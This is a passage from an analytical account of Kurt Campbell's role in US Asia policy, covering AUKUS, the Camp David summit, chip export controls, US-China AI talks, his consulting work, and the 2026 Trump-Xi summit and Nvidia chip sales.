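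The United States may not be able to spare the submarines, since its shipyards were building fewer than the two a year that its navy wanted. Even if the shipyards catch up, Australia will wait about a decade for the first one, so AUKUS does little to deter China in the meantime.

### Camp David and the missing trade offer

The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and South Korea, but those two countries often refused to work together because of Japan's colonial rule of Korea from 1910 to 1945. On 18 August 2023 Biden met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and President Yoon Suk Yeol at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. They agreed to meet every year, hold regular joint exercises, share warnings of North Korean missile launches in real time, and consult quickly about common threats. The promise to consult did not oblige any of them to defend the others.

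Newsday credited Campbell with helping to ease the tensions between Tokyo and Seoul. Yoon took the larger risk in March 2023, when he offered to use Korean money to compensate Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the war. The offer was very unpopular in South Korea. Campbell worked on the follow-up, and in 2024 he hosted the Japanese and South Korean vice foreign ministers at his farm in Virginia for talks and barbecue. By his count, the three governments had started more than fifty joint projects since Camp David.

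The arrangement depended heavily on the leaders who made it. Kishida left office in October 2024, and South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon that December after he declared martial law, a decision Campbell publicly called a bad misjudgement. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, had attacked his approach to Japan but largely kept to it, which suggests that the cooperation was more durable than it had seemed.

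Trade was the biggest gap in the policy. Asian governments wanted better access to the American market, which Biden would not offer. Campbell had argued for the TPP in *The Pivot*, and in 2021 he compared having no economic strategy for Asia to working with one or both hands tied. China applied to join the TPP's successor the day after the AUKUS announcement.

The administration responded with the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which it began discussing with Asian governments in late 2021 and launched in May 2022. It then negotiated the details with 13 other countries. The framework included a supply chain agreement but no tariff cuts, and the part on trade rules stalled in November 2023 when Democrats in Congress objected. Campbell defended the framework in public, but his old argument for the TPP was still better, because a government asked to loosen its ties with China will want to know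 where else it can sell.

### Chip controls and derisking

Biden's strongest economic measure was to restrict exports of chip technology to China. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines to make advanced chips, and it would usually refuse them. Americans also needed a licence to help China's advanced chip factories. The rules on AI chips also covered foreign manufacturers that used American technology, which nearly all did. The department tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market.

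Chipmaking machines were harder to control because foreign firms also make them. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other essential equipment. If these firms had kept selling freely to China, American companies would have lost business and the American controls would have hurt China much less. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. The Netherlands had kept the company's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

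Campbell explained and defended the controls, but he does not appear to have designed them or persuaded the Dutch and Japanese to join. The Commerce Department wrote the rules, and the NSC official most closely associated with them was Tarun Chhabra, the council's senior director for technology. Campbell told Davis that the administration had picked out a few technologies in which the United States had to stay ahead, and that it worried about Chinese military uses of AI, facial recognition and hypersonic weapons. He called this "narrow derisking" and distinguished it from a "broad decoupling".

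Davis asked whether the real aim was "hobbling China". Campbell denied it and pointed to record trade between the two countries in 2022. That is weak evidence, since a country can buy more soybeans and furniture while losing access to the technology it most wants. In April 2024 he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024) that 2023 had been "an absolute banner year in trade", but trade in goods had fallen that year by about a sixth, from $690 billion to $575 billion.

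Chhabra gave a fuller defence of the controls on 24 June 2024, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024). He said they were meant to keep the most advanced AI from China's army and intelligence services. Their legal basis drew on the use of supercomputers to design nuclear and other weapons, but officials now worried just as much about the military and intelligence uses of large language models. He conceded that the controls might do some damage to China's economy but denied that this was their purpose.

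That denial is believable, but the same chips can train a model for a bank or for an army, so the United States cannot withhold them from one without withholding them from the other. Sullivan had also said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. When ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider asked a year later whether this was still policy, Campbell spoke more mildly of keeping a competitive edge. Pressed to choose, he said he worried more about controls being too loose than too tight. Although derisking covered few products, it was bound to have a broad effect on China's AI industry.

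Another objection was that the controls would push China to make its own chips. Xi seems to have encouraged this view. Stephen Orlins, the National Committee's president, had recently heard Xi recall how China under Mao carried on after the Soviet Union withdrew its machinery, and Campbell said Xi had told American officials the same story. Chhabra replied that China had decided to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and that the only choice left was whether to keep supplying it in the meantime. This dispute returned when Trump loosened the controls. Campbell thought restrictions mattered less than "running faster", by which he meant American investment in new technology.

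### Deputy secretary of state

Biden nominated Campbell as deputy secretary of state in November 2023. The Senate confirmed him 92 to 5 on 6 February 2024, and he took office six days later. The White House did not replace him as coordinator. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told VOA that Campbell's presence at the State Department would do much to make up for his absence from the White House.

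Much of his work there concerned China's support for Russia. Campbell told the National Committee that China had at first supplied machine tools and other goods with military uses because it feared that Putin might fall. By April 2024, he said, Russia had almost completely rebuilt its forces and threatened more than Ukraine. He took this message to NATO governments and warned Beijing that relations would suffer. In June the administration penalized dozens of Chinese firms, but China's support continued. Campbell himself doubted that Washington could separate Xi from Putin. The two leaders had met some fifty times and expected attempts to divide them.

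He also dealt with a new confrontation between China and the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, where China's coast guard was obstructing supplies to a Philippine outpost. In 2012 he had worked almost alone in carrying messages between the two governments over Scarborough Shoal. He said at the Council that the United States was now consulting more than a dozen countries about the new dispute.

Campbell argued in his speech there that American attention to Asia would last this time because it rested on a network of allies and had support in both parties. The other speakers were less sure. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, said that managing competition sounded like the failed détente with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and that the United States should try to win. Elbridge Colby, who had worked in Trump's Pentagon, thought the United States had far more commitments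 than it could meet at once. Colby's objection is harder for Campbell to answer, since new partnerships do not by themselves produce more ships or missiles.

A remark by Campbell about Chinese students drew the most attention that day. When a former CIA official asked about the roughly 300,000 of them at American universities, Campbell said he wanted more to study "the humanities and social sciences, not particle physics". He said universities could limit their access to some laboratories, and that the United States should look mainly to India for the foreign scientists and engineers it needed. He also wanted more Americans to study in China, where their numbers had collapsed.

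*Not allowing Chinese to study sciences?* (2024), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused Campbell of racism. Dawn's *US needs Chinese students in humanities, not sciences* discussed his remark alongside the China Initiative, a Trump-era anti-espionage programme that the Biden administration had ended after critics said it encouraged racial profiling. Experts who spoke to The PIE News, which covers international education, called the remark "unfortunate" but did not think he had meant to announce a new policy.

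It also seemed to conflict with his other arguments. In 2019 he and Sullivan had warned that too many restrictions would cut the United States off from foreign talent. Later that morning Maher Bitar, another NSC official, listed the people who build AI among the country's main advantages in the field. Many of those people first came as students from China.

### Talks with Beijing on AI

At their meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra helped lead the American side, while China sent the foreign ministry's director for North America, who was not an AI specialist. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Americans wanted to rank the dangers of military AI, compare ways of testing it, and get China to commit to human control over nuclear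 weapons. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet for a second round before Biden left office.

At the Council in June, Chhabra said that the two governments did not yet agree on the main risks. Chinese officials sometimes told the Americans that rich Western countries could afford to worry about safety while China concentrated on putting AI to use. Chhabra also ruled out bargaining over the chip controls in these talks. This protected the controls but meant China could not get what it most wanted from the Americans by taking part.

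Campbell and Chhabra gave different impressions of China's position that day. Campbell said that both countries understood "on some level" the dangers of AI in military command, especially for nuclear weapons. He thought Beijing might discuss these dangers even though it refused any talks that could limit its growing arsenal. When asked whether China accepted the American view that autonomous systems should have no part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons, Chhabra said, "Not agreed by China to date." The Washington Times reported that China had rejected the principle in Geneva, though Chhabra did not say so at the event.

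The two statements are compatible, because a government can see a danger without accepting a rule against it. China may also have been reluctant to make Washington a public promise while the two countries were arguing about chips and Taiwan. Campbell had modest hopes for such talks. He recalled earlier crises in which Americans had called Chinese hotlines and nobody had picked up, and he was not sure the new channels would be decisive in a crisis either.

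China accepted the principle five months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. This was the two presidents' first joint statement of this kind. Whether Campbell contributed to it is unclear.

The Lima statement is a political commitment with no legal force. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Either country may still use AI to detect an attack, choose targets or advise commanders, and a false warning from such a system could mislead the person who makes the final decision. The statement also doesn't restrict AI in conventional weapons or provide a way to verify compliance. It is valuable because Beijing publicly endorsed a principle it had declined to accept in June, and later American administrations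 can hold it to that.

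## The Asia Group, allied scale and chip sales to China

Campbell left government in January 2025 and returned to The Asia Group as chairman in February. He had founded the Washington consulting firm in 2013 with Nirav Patel, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, to advise companies that wanted to expand in Asia. According to The Asia Group's *The Hon. Dr. Kurt M. Campbell*, he advises senior executives on political and economic developments and writes a newsletter called *Already Tomorrow*. He is also a fellow in diplomacy at Georgetown University and sits on the boards of CNAS and CARE, an aid organisation.

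### The firm and its clients

The Asia Group has hired several former officials. Richard Verma joined in 2017, months after stepping down as ambassador to India, and Kurt Tong joined in 2019 after serving as consul general in Hong Kong. Their knowledge and contacts are a large part of what such a firm sells. This raises the concern that officials may favour companies that have paid them or might pay them later. In March 2013, weeks after Campbell left the State Department, Josh Rogin reported in *Foreign Policy* that the new firm was pursuing a contract in Myanmar, a country Campbell had just helped to open up.

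The financial disclosure Campbell filed when he joined Biden's White House in 2021 is the best public evidence about his own clients. Those he had personally advised included the consultancy McKinsey and three large weapons makers, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. He gave up his post at The Asia Group when he took office. Federal law barred him from working on matters in which he had a financial stake, and Biden's ethics pledge barred appointees for two years from working on contracts and other specific matters involving former clients.

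Those rules still allowed him to work on broad policy. He spent four years promoting closer military ties with allies, and weapons makers gain when allies buy more. But he had been arguing for strong alliances since the 1990s, long before he had such clients, so their interests are a poor explanation for his views.

Since 2025, outsiders have had less information about Campbell's clients. A former senior official may not lobby his old department for a year, but he can advise companies immediately, and private consultants do not have to file disclosure forms. Readers of Campbell's recent essays therefore cannot tell whether a current client would benefit from what he recommends.

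### "Underestimating China"

Two months after Campbell returned to the firm, he and Doshi published "Underestimating China" in *Foreign Affairs*. They thought American opinion had swung too far since the pandemic, when many people in Washington expected China to overtake the United States. With China's economy slowing and American companies ahead in AI, many had since decided that it never would, which Campbell and Doshi considered just as mistaken and more dangerous.

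Campbell and Doshi began with the decline of Britain. It industrialised first and dominated the world from a small island, but its methods spread to bigger countries. Between 1870 and 1910 Britain doubled its steel production to 6.5 million tons, while Germany reached 12 million and the United States 23 million. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half. The two concluded that once countries become about equally productive, the larger ones win. They distinguished size from "scale", which is the ability to turn size into efficiency and power. Some British thinkers saw the danger and wanted to unite Britain with Canada, Australia and other colonies in a "Greater Britain", but the colonies developed separately.

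Campbell and Doshi argued that China now has the advantage the United States once had over Britain. China makes 13 times as much steel and three times as many cars as the United States, produces about 90 percent of the world's solar panels and refined rare earths, and installs half of the world's new industrial robots. They expected its navy to have about 435 vessels within five years, compared with 300 for the United States.

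They admitted that China has serious economic problems, but doubted that these would weaken it soon enough to matter. China's population is ageing, but until 2050 the country will have fewer dependants per worker than Japan has today. Its total debt is about three times its annual output, similar to the American level.

Campbell and Doshi concluded that the United States can match China only with its allies. They added up the economies of the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Canada, Mexico and New Zealand.

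| Measure | United States and China | Coalition and China |
|---|---|---|
| Economy at market exchange rates | The United States is larger | $60 trillion to $18 trillion |
| Economy adjusted for local prices | $24 trillion to $30 trillion | More than twice China's |
| Share of world manufacturing | About 15 percent to 30 percent | About half to one-third |
| Largest trading partner | China, for 120 states | The coalition, for almost all states |

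They called the pooling of these resources allied scale. It would require far more than joint exercises and summit meetings. Japan and South Korea might help build American ships, and Taiwan might build chip plants in the United States. Washington would share its best military technology more freely. The members would also adopt common export controls and impose shared tariffs on Chinese goods.

This was close to the grand coalition that Campbell and Doshi had rejected as unworkable in January 2021.

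### Objections to allied scale

Some critics think Campbell and Doshi exaggerate the threat. The Libertarian Institute's *Manufacturing a Menace* (2025) called their essay a polished version of the "alarmist narrative" that has guided American strategy since the Cold War. Several scholars whom Campbell and Doshi set out to refute, including Michael Beckley, Stephen Brooks and Ben Vagle, think the United States still has a commanding lead.

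Some of the essay's figures look more alarming than they should. Campbell and Doshi put China's shipbuilding capacity at 200 times that of the United States, but Doshi told Schneider that the ratio for warships is only about three. Most of the difference is in merchant ships, which can't fight but would matter in a long war. The comparison of the two economies also depends on whether it adjusts for local prices, which makes sense for soldiers' pay and weapons made at home but much less for imported oil or machinery.

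Campbell and Doshi accepted that Washington had overestimated earlier rivals, but argued that complacency was the greater risk and that fear of decline has often pushed Americans to improve their country. Doshi agreed with Schneider that allied scale is like an insurance policy, worth buying even if China may fail. This is a good answer to anyone who is merely unsure about China's future, but it does not settle how much allied scale should cost, and a tariff wall around half of the world's manufacturing would be expensive.

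Beckley's deeper objection, which he set out in a 2018 academic article, is that total output overstates the power of populous countries because they use so much of it to feed, police and care for their own people. China had a huge economy in the nineteenth century and still lost wars to Britain. Campbell and Doshi tried to answer this by distinguishing scale from size. Their rule applies only when productivity is similar, which is true of Chinese shipyards and battery factories but not yet of the whole Chinese economy.

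By the same definition, the coalition has size but not scale. Its members have separate governments, budgets and armies, and their combined economic size does not make them act together. Doshi conceded at a 2026 conference that the allied advantage was "entirely theoretical" so far, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

The most practical difficulty is that the allies may not want to join. Many of them trade more with China than with the United States, and India has avoided formal alliances since independence. A shared tariff wall would require them to give up Chinese business, and Biden had been unable to offer even ordinary trade concessions in return.

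Trump's tariffs made this harder. In September 2025 Campbell and Doshi wrote a *New York Times* article, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *America alone can't match China. With allies, it just might* (2025). They pointed out that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had just made his first visit to China in seven years, after Trump imposed high tariffs on Indian goods. They allowed that Trump's pressure might work. South Korea had offered large investments in American shipbuilding, and Europe was spending more on defence. They wanted him to use his leverage to get more commitments like these, and to stop fighting over matters such as rice exports to Japan.

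By May 2026 Campbell was gloomier. In Economy (2026), an interview by the China scholar Elizabeth Economy at Stanford's Hoover Institution, he said that many allies were carefully repairing ties with Beijing. He expected most of them to come back to the United States eventually, for lack of a better option, but without the old trust. He compared the future relationship to "a loveless marriage" in which the couple still agree on who mows the lawn. He also said that every administration, including Biden's, had done too little to treat allies as equals, which is a fair criticism of his own record given how France learned about AUKUS.

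### The Beijing summit

Trump travelled to Beijing that same week to meet Xi. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Campbell had likened the summit to single combat, the ancient practice in which two champions fight in place of their armies. His example was Hector, whose death in a duel with Achilles meant that Troy was lost, although its army was still ready to defend it. He thought one leader's mistake in Beijing could similarly undo advantages the United States had built up over years.

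Campbell explained his reasoning to Mira Rapp-Hooper in *Single Combat*, a podcast episode recorded just before the talks. The Asia Group produces the podcast, and Rapp-Hooper is an adviser there who worked with Campbell at the White House. Both expected modest agreements on farm goods, Boeing aircraft and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Campbell was more worried about what Trump might concede on the spot, especially by relaxing limits on technology or changing the careful wording that American presidents use about Taiwan. He said even a small change could shake confidence in Taipei and make Beijing overconfident.

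Campbell had favoured leader-level talks with Xi, so he objected to the lack of preparation rather than to the summit itself. Trump acted as his own "China desk officer" and ignored the specialists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran most of the planning, which the national security adviser had usually done. Campbell could not tell whether Trump wanted to run Asia jointly with Xi or to gain time to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. He suspected that senior officials did not know either.

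Economy spoke to Campbell on 14 May, while the two presidents were meeting. He told her that the war with Iran had weakened Trump's bargaining position, because the United States had moved ships, Marines and other forces from Asia to the Gulf. He feared that Beijing would present the summit as a "G2", an arrangement in which two great powers settle Asia's affairs without involving other countries.

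Economy disagreed. She noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just said policy on Taiwan was unchanged, and that the administration was competing hard with China in technology, trade and defence. She also doubted that China could take advantage of Washington's loss of trust. Campbell agreed on this last point, and added that Beijing tends to overreach and drive its neighbours back towards the United States.

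Later events have partly supported each of them. By mid-September the administration had still not announced a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan that Congress had approved in advance, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). But when Xi came to the White House on 24 September, he and Trump agreed on little that resembled a G2. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), they set up new channels on trade and investment and launched a dialogue on AI. They left Taiwan and technology unresolved.

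Campbell was in Tokyo four days later. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美前高官憋不住了* (2026), relayed a report by Japan's Kyodo agency in which he said that Beijing was shaping Trump's views very effectively and trying to divide the United States from Japan. He recalled that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had met Trump repeatedly during Trump's first term to explain why allies mattered. Now, he said, China was making that kind of effort to influence the president. He cited Trump's description of the United States and China as allies in the Second World War as a sign of China's success. This is thin evidence, since the two countries did fight on the same side, although the Chinese government of the time later fled to Taiwan. The suspended arms sales and shelved talks with Taipei, which he also mentioned, are much better evidence.

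### Selling AI chips to China

Trump had already loosened the chip controls that Campbell defended in office. In the summer of 2025, Trump let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had made less powerful to comply with earlier limits. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Campbell and Doshi had warned in their September article against giving China access to American chips in exchange for "hazy promises" to buy American goods. They expected such a deal to do lasting damage in return for short-term benefits, partly because allies would conclude that Washington was courting their rival while punishing them.

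Trump's officials have a serious argument for the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Campbell attributed the same idea to David Sacks, who had been one of Trump's main advisers on AI. Developers write their programs for a particular kind of chip, and switching takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch to Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Huawei then loses sales and the feedback it needs to improve, while Nvidia earns money for research. A ban instead gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

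Campbell told Rapp-Hooper that this was "a profound misreading" of Xi. In every strategic text by Xi that Campbell had seen, the most important goal was to master technology and rely less on foreign chips. China would therefore buy American chips for as long as they were useful and keep building its own. He was also concerned that Washington might let China import more chipmaking equipment. The dependence argument does little to justify such imports, because the machines would help China make the chips it now has to buy.

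Campbell named AI among the big issues that Trump and Xi ought to discuss, but he worried that Trump might lift restrictions during such talks.

Beijing's behaviour suggests that Campbell is right about its aims. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after Trump allowed its sale, which a government content to depend on Nvidia would not do. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not moving. This is weaker evidence, because American conditions may have caused the delay as much as Chinese reluctance did.

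Chinese companies still want the best American chips. In November 2026 a scandal over advanced chips reaching China embroiled Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and divided Trump's cabinet. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Supporters of the sales can fairly cite this demand as evidence that Chinese chips are not yet good enough and that China depends to some extent on American ones.

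But present demand does not show that China will stay dependent. Its companies want the best chips now, while its government wants them to need fewer foreign chips later, and Beijing can pursue both aims by importing chips while subsidising domestic replacements. Campbell's argument is stronger on this point, but his position is incomplete. If Xi is determined to make China self-reliant whatever Washington does, restrictions can only delay him, and Campbell did not tell Rapp-Hooper how long a delay he expected or how the United States should use the time.
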